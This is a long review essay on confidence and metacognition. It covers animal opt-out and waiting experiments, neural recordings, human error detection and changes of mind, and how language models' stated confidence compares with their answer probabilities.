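Ignoring the limits on the delay, a rat that arrives 90% sure should be 55% sure after three seconds, and one that arrives 60% sure should be down to 17%. Dividing this probability by τ gives the rate at which the rat can expect water. It should leave once that rate drops below κ, the average rate at which it earns water over the session. Solving for t gives the best waiting time:

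t = τ·[ln(C / (1 − C)) + ln((1 − κτ) / κτ)]

If the rat earns one drop every ten seconds on average, it should wait 5.9 seconds when it is 90% sure and 3.2 seconds when it is 60% sure. The best waiting time rises with the log-odds of being correct, but it also depends on how long rewards usually take and how much the rat could earn by moving on, so a five-second wait doesn't correspond to any fixed probability.

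The rats behaved much as the model predicts. Their accuracy rose from chance on trials with the shortest waits to nearly perfect on those with the longest, and their waits followed the folded X. Lak and colleagues conclude that only models that include the probability of being correct can explain the waits. That conclusion is too strong, because a rat that waited longer when the mixture seemed further from 50:50 could behave the same way.

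### Taking a sure reward

Kiani and Shadlen (2009), in *Representation of Confidence Associated with a Decision by Neurons*, let two monkeys opt out of risky choices. The monkeys watched moving dots for 100 to 900 milliseconds, waited, and then looked at one of two targets to indicate the direction of motion. On a random half of the trials, a third target appeared during the wait. Looking at it earned a guaranteed reward about 80% as large as the one for a correct answer. The monkeys couldn't know whether this target would appear, and it came at least half a second after the dots had vanished, so they had good reason to decide on a direction in every trial.

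An error earned nothing, so choosing a direction was better than taking the sure reward only if the chance of being right was above about 0.8, or slightly higher given the short time-out after errors. The monkeys took the sure reward more often when the motion was weak or brief. Researchers have since adapted the design for language models by letting them abstain instead of answering.

Lak and colleagues prefer waiting times because they provide both a choice and a graded measure of confidence on the same trial. When a monkey takes the sure reward, the experimenter doesn't learn which direction it would have chosen.

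### Could the animals have learned which trials pay?

Both methods face the objection that an animal could behave this way without judging its own choice. Over thousands of trials, it could learn that weak motion or evenly mixed odours often lead to no reward, and opt out or leave early whenever it encountered them. This would be cue-based inference, since an observer who saw the stimulus could do the same.

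Researchers can tell whether an animal judges its choice with the signal that made it by comparing trials with the same stimulus. In the dots model with d′ = 1, an animal that always answers is right 69% of the time. If it opts out whenever the measurement is less than 0.5 from the boundary, it opts out of 34% of the trials and its accuracy on the rest rises to 76%. If it uses only the stimulus to decide when to opt out, its accuracy stays at 69%, because the trials it opts out of are no harder than the others with that stimulus.

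Kiani and Shadlen found that, at almost every motion strength and viewing time, the monkeys were more accurate when they turned down the sure reward than when it wasn't offered. The improvement remained when the experimenters repeated the same pattern of dots, so the monkeys were using something internal that varied from trial to trial. The rats' waiting times contained similar information, since for mixtures of intermediate difficulty, choices with long waits were more accurate.

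Rewards on recent trials had some influence on how long the rats waited. Seven of the ten rats waited longer after a correct trial, and five waited longer after a trial with a long wait. But Lak and colleagues found that these effects did not significantly change how waiting time depended on confidence.

A monkey might also learn that a weak internal signal for either direction often leads to no reward, and opt out whenever it has one. Repeating the stimulus can't rule this out, and Kiani and Shadlen accept that such learning could explain the bets without metacognition. The monkey would still be reading its decision variable, but its bet could express either the probability of being correct or the expected reward. When every correct answer earns the same amount, the expected reward rises with the probability of being correct.

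Lapses of attention are harder to rule out. If a monkey opts out when it hasn't been paying attention, its accuracy on the remaining trials will also improve, even with identical stimuli. Lak and colleagues raise this problem for all opt-out tasks.

### One signal in the parietal cortex

Kiani and Shadlen recorded from 70 neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP), a region of the parietal cortex involved in planning eye movements. Each neuron responds most when the monkey plans to look at a particular part of the screen, and the experimenters placed one of the direction targets there. The neuron fires faster as evidence accumulates for that target and more slowly as it accumulates for the opposite one. Earlier experiments had led researchers to treat this activity as the decision variable.

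When the monkey later took the sure reward, the firing had settled at an intermediate level before the third target appeared. Relative to each neuron's activity just before the motion began, the firing was 0.20 lower than before choices of the neuron's own target and 0.18 higher than before choices of the opposite target.

The intermediate average does not appear to come from a mixture of trials with high and low firing, because firing rates varied significantly less than such a mixture would. Random fluctuations in a neuron's activity also helped predict the bet, including when the dots were identical. Another 19 neurons, which responded to the location of the sure target, carried no information about the bet until that target appeared. This suggests that the monkeys first decided between two directions and considered the sure reward afterwards.

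The firing therefore resembles the measurement x in the dots model, whose sign gives the choice and whose size gives the confidence. In Kiani and Shadlen's model, however, confidence is a readout of the decision variable combined with the time the decision took. Suppose the motion is weak on half the trials, adding an average of 0.5 units of evidence per second, and strong on the other half, adding an average of 2, with noise whose standard deviation reaches 1 after one second. If the total is +1 after half a second, "right" is correct with a probability of 87%. If the total is +1 after three seconds, the probability is only 73%, because strong motion would probably have produced much more evidence by then.

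The model has only three adjustable parameters. Kiani and Shadlen fitted them to how often the monkeys took the sure reward and to their accuracy on trials without that option. The model then predicted the monkeys' accuracy when they turned the sure reward down. *Bayesian inference with incomplete knowledge explains perceptual confidence* (Khalvati, Kiani and Rao, 2021) likewise explained monkeys' accuracy and predicted their confidence in this kind of task. Its model also reproduces known mismatches between confidence and accuracy, which supports the view that some apparent departures from Bayesian confidence come from incomplete knowledge of the task.

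In a 2008 study, members of the team behind the waiting experiment found similar evidence in rats. They recorded from the orbitofrontal cortex, a region above the eye sockets involved in predicting rewards, while the rats sorted odour mixtures. Many single neurons fired at rates that closely matched the predictions of confidence models, and learned associations between odours and outcomes could not readily explain the match. When rewards were delayed, the rats could keep waiting or restart, and they were more willing to wait when the models predicted higher confidence. The researchers argued that simple operations can compute confidence along with the choice, so even a rat's brain can do it.

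Recordings can show that a signal is present without showing that the animal uses it. The orbitofrontal neurons might compute confidence themselves or receive it from another area.

### Stimulating the evidence

Fetsch, Kiani and colleagues (2014), in *Effects of Cortical Microstimulation on Confidence in a Perceptual Decision*, changed the evidence itself by sending weak electrical currents into MT and MST while two monkeys did the dots task with the sure reward. Neurons in these two areas of the visual cortex respond to particular directions of motion. Stimulating neurons that respond most to rightward motion makes a monkey answer "right" more often, as if the dots had moved a little more to the right.

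If the bets are based on the same evidence as the choices, they should shift by a matching amount. In the dots model, adding 1 to a measurement of +0.5 makes a hesitant "right" much more confident, while adding 1 to −1.5 makes a confident "left" hesitant. Stimulation should therefore reduce opting out when the real motion is in the neurons' preferred direction and increase it when the motion is in the opposite direction.

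Fetsch and colleagues found that stimulation shifted both the monkeys' choices and their bets. Across 63 stimulation sites, the two shifts had a correlation of 0.87. When the researchers estimated the effect of stimulation from the bets alone, that estimate predicted the choices well. The monkeys kept treating the artificial signal as real motion even though this earned them fewer rewards.

These results also make lapses of attention a poor explanation for the bets. Inattention might make a monkey opt out more often, but it wouldn't make opting out rarer for one direction of motion and more common for the other. The monkeys did show a general loss of confidence when the experimenters used a current about ten times stronger at eight sites. A current that strong activates neurons with many different preferred directions. The monkeys became worse at judging the motion, and their rate of opting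 out rose from 45% to 49%.

A later experiment with the same task, *Focal optogenetic suppression in macaque area MT biases direction discrimination* (2018), used light to suppress MT neurons instead of exciting them. This again biased choice and confidence, but only temporarily.

However, MT and MST supply evidence about motion, and changing that evidence affects any later process that uses it. Stimulation would shift the choices and the bets together even if one brain circuit made the choice and another assessed it, as long as both received their input from these areas. The experiments therefore show that choice and confidence share evidence, but they can't show that a single computation produces both.

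### Silencing the areas that use it

To look for a separate stage, Lak and colleagues silenced the orbitofrontal cortex in four rats with muscimol, a drug that suppresses neural activity. The rats sorted the odours as accurately as before and waited as long on average, but their waits depended much less on whether they were right. They now left earlier after correct choices and stayed longer after errors.

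A general loss of patience would have shortened both kinds of wait. In three other rats, whose implants had missed the intended part of the orbitofrontal cortex, the drug affected neither accuracy nor waiting. Two rats whose implants also reached the piriform cortex, an area that processes smell, became less accurate. These groups are small, but the results make it unlikely that an injection anywhere near the front of the brain would have had the same effect.

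Acting on confidence therefore requires a stage that making the choice does not, but this stage doesn't have to evaluate the answer again. Lak and colleagues think the brain probably computes choice and confidence together, then passes the confidence to the orbitofrontal cortex. If so, silencing the area would interrupt this transfer and leave the decision signal intact. The experiment would give the same result if the orbitofrontal cortex made its own assessment from partly different evidence, so it can't distinguish a first-order readout from a second-order evaluation.

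The orbitofrontal cortex may also have a wider role in deciding how long to wait before acting. When researchers silenced it in eight mice whose response times normally shifted with the experimental condition, the peaks of those times stopped shifting (*Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to context-dependent timing under ambiguity*, 2026). The task did not measure confidence, but the result suggests that the rats may have lost the ability to adjust their waits to what they knew, even if their confidence was intact.

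Komura and colleagues (2013), in *Responses of pulvinar neurons reflect a subject's confidence in visual categorization*, found that activity in the pulvinar, a part of the thalamus involved in vision, followed monkeys' confidence. When they silenced the pulvinar, the monkeys opted out more often but categorized what they saw as well as before. This again suggests that betting and choosing are separable, though Lak and colleagues point out that the monkeys may have become more cautious or less attentive.

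*Dorsal pulvinar inactivation leads to spatial selection bias without perceptual deficit* (2024) provides another possible explanation. Researchers silenced the dorsal pulvinar on one side of the brain while two monkeys judged colours. The monkeys' ability to tell the colours apart hardly changed, but they became less inclined to choose stimuli on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced pulvinar. If a monkey opts out by choosing a target on the screen, such a bias could change how often it opts out, regardless of its confidence. Waiting times avoid this problem because the animal has already chosen a side, so the results from rats are stronger evidence for a separable stage.

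### Recent recordings from the same area

It is harder to explain how LIP activity could serve both choice and confidence when animals decide in their own time. In many models, the evidence for each answer accumulates separately until one total reaches a threshold. The winning total should then be about the same whether the answer is right or wrong, which seems to leave no information for judging confidence.

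In *A population representation of the confidence in a decision*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2025) recorded from many LIP neurons at once during such a task. Shortly before the monkey moved its eyes, the neurons that represented one of the targets carried information about whether the choice was correct. The researchers showed that this information would produce the behavioural signs of confidence seen in people. This makes a shared source more plausible. But the monkeys only had to report the direction, so the experiment does not show that they would have used the information to place a bet.

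In *Behavioral demands organize a decision process into distinct yet coordinated neural representations*, Zylberberg and Shadlen (2026) trained monkeys to look first at a neutral target to show that they had finished deciding, and only later at one of two others to show what they had decided. LIP represented the decision in distinct but coordinated ways. The experiment was not about confidence, but it complicates the argument from the earlier recordings. Even if choice and confidence both depend on activity in LIP, they may draw on different signals within it.

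## Is human confidence settled with the choice or worked out afterwards?

In experiments that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Patrick Rabbitt gave people simple tasks to do at speed, and they reliably noticed and corrected their own errors without feedback. *Metacognition in human decision-making* (Yeung and Summerfield, 2012), a review of this research, reports that some corrections came within 10 to 20 milliseconds of the wrong response. Nobody can react that quickly, so the correction must have been under way before the person had finished making the error.

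These errors are hard to explain if confidence is a first-order readout, meaning that one signal determines both the choice and the confidence. On that account, a person whose signal favours another answer should have chosen that answer in the first place.

### What a first-order readout can't report

Suppose a person works out a probability for each possible answer, chooses the most probable one and reports its probability as confidence. With two answers, the probabilities add up to 1, so the larger one can't be below 0.5. The lowest possible report is "I was guessing", and the person can never report that the answer was probably wrong.

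With more possible answers, the minimum is lower, because the largest of K probabilities can be as low as 1/K. If a question has ten possible answers, the best one might have a probability of 0.2 and the other nine about 0.09 each. A person who chose the best one could then correctly say "I'm probably wrong" without being able to name a better answer. The same goes for a language model that gives its most probable answer and reports that probability.

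A first-order readout can therefore produce low confidence, but it can't indicate that another answer is more likely than the chosen one. Two-choice tasks are a good test of this kind of error detection, because "I'm probably wrong" in such a task means that the other answer is more likely.

The limit holds even if a person distorts the confidence scale. A very underconfident person might say "30%" for answers that have a 60% chance of being right, but most of those answers would still be right. If the choices follow the evidence, no report computed from the same evidence can pick out a group of answers that are mostly wrong.

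The limit assumes that people choose the answer they consider most probable, so it doesn't cover someone who chooses a less likely answer because it pays three times as much. It also doesn't cover slips, where the signal favours "right" but the person presses "left". Some errors in speeded tasks may be slips, which a person could detect by comparing the signal with the key they pressed, without further evidence about the stimulus.

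### Three accounts in one notation

Fleming and Daw used the moving-dots task to describe three accounts of confidence in the same terms. The true direction d is +1 for right and −1 for left. The person answers "right" if a signal X_act is above zero, and judges that answer using a signal X_conf. The accounts differ in how X_act and X_conf are related.

In a first-order readout, the two signals are identical: X_conf = X_act.

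If evidence continues to accumulate after the choice, confidence depends on the evidence used for the choice plus any that arrives later (X_conf = X_act + X_new). Pleskac and Busemeyer proposed an influential model of this kind in 2010. New evidence usually supports a correct choice, but after an error, which is often due to noise, it tends to favour the other answer. Suppose a person is right 84% of the time and then receives a second, independent measurement as good as the first. By adding the two, they would recognize about 67% of their errors and turn against only 3% of their correct choices.

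In a second-order evaluation, X_conf is a separate signal about the same motion. It has its own noise, σ_conf, alongside the choice signal's noise, σ_act, and the two signals have a correlation ρ. The person can't observe X_act, but does know which action, a, it led to. Bayes' rule then gives

P(d | X_conf, a) ∝ P(d | X_conf) × P(a | X_conf, d)

The first factor is what the confidence signal alone indicates about the true direction, d. The second is how likely the person would be to choose a if d were the true direction. Confidence is the resulting probability that the choice, a, matches d.

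The second factor makes the choice itself evidence. Suppose both signals have a noise of 1 and a correlation of 0.5. If X_conf is exactly zero, it gives no evidence about the direction, yet the person should be 72% confident because their choices are usually right. If X_conf is +1 and the person answered "left", the signal alone gives "left" a probability of only 12%. Taking the choice into account raises this to 35%, so the answer was still probably wrong.

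| Account | Confidence depends on | Can it fall below 50% with two answers? | Does making the choice add information? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order readout | The signal behind the choice | No | No |
| Continued accumulation | That signal plus later evidence | Yes | No, unless the earlier evidence fades |
| Second-order evaluation | A correlated signal and the choice itself | Yes | Yes |

All three accounts can produce the folded X, so that pattern doesn't help distinguish between them. The second-order model also predicts that, for a given amount of noise in the confidence signal, people catch fewer of their errors when that signal is more correlated with the decision signal, because the two signals are then more likely to be wrong together.

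Fleming and Daw point out that the other two accounts are special cases of the second-order model. The second-order model can therefore fit any data that either of them fits, so a good fit alone is little reason to prefer it.

### Changes of mind

The best evidence for continued accumulation comes from people reversing a decision. In *Changes of mind in decision-making*, Resulaj, Kiani and colleagues (2009) asked three people to judge the direction of moving dots by pushing a handle towards a target on the left or right. The dots vanished as soon as the hand moved. On some trials, the hand set off towards one target and then curved round to the other. Most of these reversals corrected an error.

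People saw no new evidence during the movement, but they hadn't yet used all the evidence they had already seen. Visual signals take time to reach the parts of the brain that accumulate evidence, and a decision takes time to become a movement. Together, these delays lasted about 300 to 400 milliseconds, so the last dots came too late to affect the initial choice but could still lead people to revise it.

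The dots' random fluctuations supported this explanation. When people changed their minds, the dots shown just before the movement tended to favour the direction they switched to. Those late dots should have made no difference if people had only reconsidered old evidence or corrected a slip of the hand. But Resulaj and colleagues accept that their model can't explain corrections of slips or changes of mind that depend on memory.

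Van den Berg, Anandalingam and colleagues (2016), in *A common mechanism underlies changes of mind about decisions and confidence*, extended the experiment to confidence. Four people moved the handle to one of four targets to indicate both the direction and whether their confidence was high or low. The same stretch of the dots influenced their initial choice and confidence, and neither reflected roughly the last 400 milliseconds. People then revised one or both on 2% to 9% of trials, and revised their confidence more often than their choice.

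Participants' final confidence separated correct initial choices from errors better than their initial confidence did. An experimenter who had collected only the final ratings might have concluded that a separate process evaluates the choice. Van den Berg and colleagues argue that continued accumulation of evidence can explain such results without a separate process. Most experiments ask for confidence after the choice, so this explanation could apply to many of them.

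Moran, Teodorescu and Usher (2015), in *Post choice information integration*, changed the late evidence directly. In three experiments, they varied what people could see after choosing, and this changed how well people's confidence separated right answers from wrong ones. An intervention like this is stronger evidence than the fit of a model.

Recordings from inside the human brain are consistent with this account. Goueytes, Stockart and colleagues (2025), in *Evidence accumulation in the pre-supplementary motor area and insula drives confidence*, studied 24 people with epilepsy who had electrodes in their brains for medical reasons. For 13 of the 15 patients whose behaviour they modelled, continued accumulation fitted better than accumulation that stopped at the choice. On average, the model read out confidence 0.3 seconds after the decision. Activity in the pre-supplementary motor area,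 which helps prepare movements, was most closely related to decision times before the choice, and activity in the insula, a region folded deep inside the cortex, after it. But the dots stayed on the screen while the patients moved the mouse to respond, so some of the late evidence was new.

How much people gain from late evidence depends on its quality. *Gender and anxiety reveal distinct computational sources of underconfidence*, a 2026 study, notes that evidence typically accumulates more slowly after the choice than before it. Recognizing two-thirds of one's errors, as in the earlier calculation, would therefore usually take longer than making the choice.

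Late evidence doesn't explain every change of mind. Atiya, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2020), in *Changes-of-mind in the absence of new post-decision evidence*, observed changes of mind without additional evidence after the first decision. Unlike in earlier studies, most followed slow first responses, and the researchers suggest a distinct mechanism.

### How long people take to rate their confidence

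Several studies found that people give high confidence ratings faster than low ones. In some models, this happens because evidence keeps accumulating after the choice until it triggers a rating, and high ratings are triggered sooner. The pattern therefore seemed to support continued accumulation.

Chen and Rahnev (2023), in *Confidence response times*, tested a simpler explanation, that people are fastest at pressing the key they press most often. They analysed three data sets with a total of 719 people, who rated their confidence from 1 to 4. In each data set, they grouped people by their most frequent rating. That rating was also the fastest in all twelve groups, even when it was the lowest on the scale. The earlier studies probably found faster high ratings because most of their participants favoured high ratings.

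This counts against three models, including one by Moran and colleagues, in which higher confidence necessarily means a faster rating. Chen and Rahnev acknowledge that it doesn't count against the experiments in which late evidence changed people's confidence. Models that assume a fixed period of accumulation after the choice could also be consistent with the finding if they included an adjustment for how often people use each rating.

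### Is there a second evaluation as well?

People sometimes correct an error without noticing it. Yeung and Summerfield describe an experiment in which participants had to look away from a target. They corrected all their errors but noticed only half of them. An early electrical signal on the scalp, the error-related negativity, was equally strong whether or not they noticed the error. A later signal, the error positivity, appeared only for errors they noticed.

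Yeung and Summerfield conclude that further processing must take place between correcting an error and becoming aware of it. This could be a second evaluation of the choice, or a stricter threshold applied to the same accumulated evidence, so that people need more evidence to report an error than to correct it.

Other recordings suggest that continued accumulation of evidence and a separate error signal work together. In a study by Murphy and colleagues, a brain signal associated with accumulating evidence kept rising after a wrong response and predicted whether and when people would report the error. A second signal, from the frontal cortex, affected how much this late evidence influenced their reports. Fleming (2016) suggests in *Changing our minds about changes of mind* that a quick, rough error signal may trigger further accumulation to check whether the choice was wrong.

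The second-order model predicts that making a choice should change the confidence that follows it. People who rate their confidence after choosing should be less confident overall than if they rate it beforehand, and their ratings should better separate right answers from wrong ones. Fleming and Daw tested this with a published experiment by Siedlecka and colleagues, who asked people whether a word was the solution to an anagram. The ratings of people who chose first did separate right from wrong better. They were also lower, but not significantly. This favours the second-order model, though the same effect could appear if people kept accumulating evidence while forgetting some of what came earlier, because their choice would then preserve information they had lost.

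In *Action-Specific Disruption of Perceptual Confidence* (2015), Fleming, Maniscalco and colleagues tried to change the information about the action itself by applying magnetic pulses to the premotor cortex, which helps prepare movements. People judged faint striped patterns and answered with the left or right hand. Each pulse came either 100 milliseconds after the pattern appeared or immediately after the response. The pulses didn't change accuracy, but when they targeted the side of the brain associated with the unused hand, people's confidence was a less reliable guide to whether they were right. Pulses to the primary motor cortex, which controls movement more directly, did not have this effect.

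The researchers emphasize that these pulses lowered confidence in correct answers. Based on their fitted coefficients, the drop was less than 0.05 points on a four-point scale in the first experiment, with 17 people, and about 0.2 points in the second, with 18. In the first experiment, most of the difference came from higher confidence in errors.

A pulse after the response can't affect the choice, so if it changes confidence, the confidence wasn't yet settled. The evidence for such a change is mixed. The effect on ratings didn't differ reliably between early and late pulses, but when the researchers tested each timing separately for how well confidence distinguished right answers from wrong ones, only the early pulses had a significant effect. The results also don't establish which account is right, because the pulses might have added evidence for the other answer to an ongoing accumulation,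 made the ratings noisier, or changed the information that the action provides to a second-order evaluation.

The direction of the effect isn't settled either. *Revealing subthreshold motor contributions to perceptual confidence* reports higher confidence after slight muscle activity on either side of the body, whether or not it matched the response. It suggests that people may treat such activity as an error they have corrected.

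### A different signal need not come later

Confidence can also draw on a different signal while the person is still choosing. Samaha and Denison (2022), in *The positive evidence bias in perceptual confidence is unlikely post-decisional*, had people report the tilt of a striped pattern and their confidence with a single keypress, while the pattern was still visible. Raising the contrast of both the stripes and the surrounding noise made people more confident but no more accurate. Since people gave both reports at once, evidence processed after the choice is unlikely to explain this result. They may have based their confidence partly on how visible the pattern was.

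Hellmann and colleagues (2023) compared models of choices, confidence and response times in two experiments. The only model with an acceptable fit combined evidence for the choice, evidence accumulated after it, and a parallel estimate of how reliable the stimulus was. On this account, confidence is partly settled with the choice and partly worked out afterwards, and it draws on some information that did not determine the choice.

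Researchers have also argued for a separate system because confidence ratings are noisier than choices, but this extra noise is weak evidence for one. An ordinary choice only requires a person to judge which answer has more support, whereas a confidence rating requires them to judge how much more. Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, compared confidence ratings with choices that also required a finer judgement. They asked 319 people which of two squares contained more dots, sometimes after telling them that one answer was three times as likely or paid three times as much. The ratings and these choices were about equally noisy. A separate system could be just as noisy as the one that makes the choice, so the result doesn't rule one out.

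### When people invent their reasons

Some self-reports seem to have little connection with what produced the behaviour. In a 1977 paper, the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour with plausible theories because they can't observe its causes. In one of their experiments, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. When asked why, none mentioned the pair's position, and almost all denied that it could have mattered.

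In 2005, Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces, asked which face was more attractive, and sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected. Participants noticed no more than about a quarter of the swaps, and often gave reasons for choosing a face they hadn't chosen. The researchers called this choice blindness.

*Restoring sight in choice blindness*, a study from late 2025, found that many people who appeared not to notice that their choice had been swapped had noticed without saying so. People who had been confident in their choice were more likely to report the swap at the time. This difference disappeared when the researchers asked afterwards, because people had also noticed swaps after choices they were unsure about. Some of those who noticed but said nothing may have changed their minds and accepted the other option.

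These findings concern people's reasons for choosing, and they don't transfer directly to confidence. When people give a reason, they are claiming to know what caused their choice. The shoppers couldn't have discovered the effect of position from a single decision, since it only showed up when researchers compared many shoppers. But a person can estimate whether an answer is correct, which is what confidence expresses, without knowing what caused the answer. Researchers can also check confidence against accuracy, which they couldn't do for the stockings or faces because there was no correct choice. People can detect their own errors, which shows that their confidence contains real information about whether they were right.

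People may still invent their reasons for being confident, such as "the dots were very clear". The second-order model also implies that a false belief about one's choice could distort the confidence itself. Suppose the person in the earlier example, where the confidence signal is exactly zero, answered "left" but believes they answered "right". They would count the imagined choice as evidence and be 72% confident in "right", when the probability that "right" is correct is actually 28%.

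## How closely do language models' stated confidence and answer probabilities agree?

Researchers can often read a language model's answer probability, one candidate for the decision variable, directly from the output and compare it with the confidence the model states. In people and animals, they have to infer the decision variable from behaviour or recordings.

To get a stated confidence, researchers ask the model for a number or a phrase along with its answer. To get the answer probability on a multiple-choice question, they rescale the model's scores for the option letters into probabilities that add up to 1. They can also measure agreement across repeated samples or, for free text, semantic entropy, which is higher when the samples vary more in meaning.

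If a model answers with a single letter and doesn't reason first, repeated sampling estimates the probability of each letter. A letter with a probability of 0.62 should come up in about 62 of 100 runs if the sampling settings leave the probabilities unchanged.

### Early results

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, found that large models' answer probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions if the prompt listed the options with letters. Models trained on human feedback looked miscalibrated, but a simple rescaling of their scores corrected much of this. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, then reported that such models' stated confidence was often better calibrated than their probabilities. On trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.024 for stated confidence and 0.078 for the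 probabilities. But many companies didn't release token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated them from ten sampled answers, and were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement across samples.

Later studies reached conflicting conclusions, and *Same Answer, Different Confidence* provides a likely reason. Its experiments kept each answer and stated confidence fixed, and changed only the text that came before the answer when measuring its probability. The answers had an average probability of 0.15 after the bare question and 0.73 after the prompt that had originally produced them. The AUROC of these probabilities, which measures how well they separate right answers from wrong ones, rose from 0.57 to 0.76. Stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.70 throughout, so it looked better than the probabilities measured after the bare question but worse than those measured after the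 original prompt.

### Thirty open models

Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with answer probabilities in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. The models stated their confidence on a scale from 0 to 10. Eight of the ten tasks had fixed answer options, on topics such as grammar, paraphrases and general knowledge.

Zhang and colleagues averaged stated confidence and answer probability over all the questions in each setting, meaning each combination of model, task and prompt. The two averages had a correlation of 0.48 across settings. Among individual questions within a setting, the correlation was only 0.135 on average, so one measure accounted for less than 2% of the variation in the other.

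Stated confidence and answer probability can agree on average even when they differ on every question. Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.95 and 0.85 to its answers to two easy questions, but states confidence of 85% and 95%. On two hard questions, the probabilities are 0.65 and 0.55, and the stated figures are 55% and 65%. Both measures average 0.90 on the easy pair and 0.60 on the hard pair, and their correlation across all four questions is 0.8. Yet within each pair, the model states more confidence in the less probable answer. Someone who used stated confidence to decide which answer in a pair to double-check would choose the more probable one.

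Even the correlation of 0.48 arises largely because instruction-tuned models, which have had further training to follow requests, were higher on both measures than base models, which have only learned to continue text. The correlation between averages was 0.26 among base models and about zero among instruction-tuned models.

The instruction-tuned models' stated confidence was also less well calibrated than the base models', with an average error of 0.287 against 0.191. Their correlation on individual questions was slightly higher, at 0.172 against 0.118, but the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

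Some additions to the prompt raised stated confidence but weakened its correlation with answer probability. In tests with three models, praise before the question raised average confidence from 8.4 to 8.8 and cut the correlation from 0.27 to 0.13. Irrelevant sentences, including one about discussing philosophy with a toaster, had similar effects. Telling the models to report the probabilities from their final layer did not significantly change either the average confidence or the correlation.

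For the two free-text tasks, Zhang and colleagues compared stated confidence with semantic entropy across five responses. For the instruction-tuned models, the correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.59 on trivia questions and from about zero to 0.25 on questions about a passage in a conversation. The researchers averaged stated confidence over the five responses, which removes some random variation and may have made these correlations higher than those on the other tasks.

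### When every report is between 90 and 100

A stated confidence can carry little information even if it comes from a good signal. For example, a model might read its answer probability perfectly on questions with two options, but convert the range from 0.5 to 1 into a scale from 90% to 100% and round to the nearest 5%. It could then report only three different values, and answers with probabilities of 0.63 and 0.87 would both get 95%. Rounding to the nearest whole number instead would preserve much more of the order, but the reports would be just as overconfident because none could fall below 90%.

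Some models state nearly the same confidence for almost every answer. Kumaran found that Gemma 4 31B stated 100 for more than 98% of its answers on one benchmark. According to *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026), instruction-tuned models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage, whether or not they are right. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) found that small open models' stated confidence was on average 25 to 60 percentage points higher than their token probabilities for the same questions.

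Answer probabilities can also bunch together. In the instruction-tuned models Zhang and colleagues studied, they were often close to 1, which leaves little variation for stated confidence to track. In settings where stated confidence varied more, it correlated more strongly with answer probability, but the gaps between the two were also larger. Zhang and colleagues describe stated confidence as a "lossy channel" from internal confidence to text. That description fits the data, but a low correlation alone can't show that information was lost, because the stated number may never have depended on the answer probability.

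### Numbers, hedges and samples in seven languages

Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026), in *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, compared four confidence measures across 23 open models and seven languages: answer probabilities, agreement among ten samples, stated percentages, and hedging phrases such as "possibly". To turn the phrases into probabilities, they asked native speakers for the lowest and highest chance of being right that each phrase seemed to express, then used these ratings to estimate values for new phrases.

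On multiple-choice questions, answer probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement across samples, hedging phrases and stated percentages. The stated percentages tended to be multiples of five. With four options, the most probable one must have a probability of at least 25%, but some stated percentages were lower, so they didn't match the answer probability.

Asking for confidence may also change the answer probability. The probability's average calibration error was 0.11 when the prompt asked only for a letter, but 0.28 when the prompt also asked for a hedge and included examples. Zhang and colleagues found a smaller effect. When they stopped asking for confidence, accuracy stayed the same and only the base models' probabilities changed significantly.

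When Terranova and colleagues removed the answer options and let five models answer freely, hedging phrases had a calibration error of 0.490, compared with 0.537 for average token probability. This is weak evidence in favor of hedging phrases, because only about a quarter of the answers were right and both measures were barely better than guessing at identifying which ones. The researchers point out that token probabilities in free text partly reflect how fluent the wording is.

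Terranova and colleagues also found that instruction tuning improved the calibration of stated confidence, whereas Zhang and colleagues found the opposite. Differences in their prompts may explain this, though neither study tested that. Zhang and colleagues showed their base models two sample answers with middling confidence scores, such as 5 and 6, which probably kept the models' stated confidence from being too high. The prompt Terranova and colleagues used for percentages had no such examples.

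The agreement also depends on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probability were about equally well calibrated in English, but in African languages the calibration error was 0.561 for stated confidence and 0.429 for token probability. The researchers used a different prompt for each measure, and the models chose the same answer under both prompts on only 73% of the African-language questions. The difference in calibration remained when the researchers counted only those questions, so it can't be due to the models choosing different answers.

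### Why one token is a poor yardstick for reasoning models

A reasoning model could write many different chains of reasoning for the same question. The overall probability that it ends up at an answer is the sum, over all these chains, of

P(chain) × P(answer | chain)

The token probability at the end of a single run is only the probability of the answer given that run's chain of reasoning, so it can be 0.99 in every run even if only six runs in ten end in the same answer.

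*Consilience for Verifier-Free Test-Time Scaling* (2026) points out that by the end of a run, a model's answer mostly restates a conclusion already in the text. The answer's probability can therefore be high even when the reasoning is poor. *The Cost of Reasoning* (2026) demonstrates this with a model that takes images and text as input. The model was asked to reason and answer several times in one conversation. After the first round, when its earlier reasoning and answer were already in the conversation, the probability of its answer rose almost to 1.

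Researchers can measure the probability partway through the reasoning instead, but the result then depends on where they stop. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* (2026), the probability of gpt-oss-20b's final answer on mathematics problems was usually close to either its level without any reasoning or its level at the end. Gemma 4 26B often settled on its final answer after 13–23% of its reasoning.

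In Kumaran's tests of models that didn't reason before answering, the answer probability separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. With reasoning models, stated confidence did better in four of seven comparisons. Kumaran attributes this to the answer token's probability capturing only a small part of a reasoning model's uncertainty.

Agreement across samples avoids the problem because each run produces a new chain of reasoning. It has not been a better guide to correctness in newer models, however. *Confidence Comes from Experience* (2026) compared it with stated confidence in four models:

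| Model | AUROC, stated | AUROC, ten samples | ECE, stated | ECE, ten samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.785 | 0.810 | 0.117 | 0.075 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.809 | 0.734 | 0.076 | 0.086 |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 0.814 | 0.786 | 0.087 | 0.092 |
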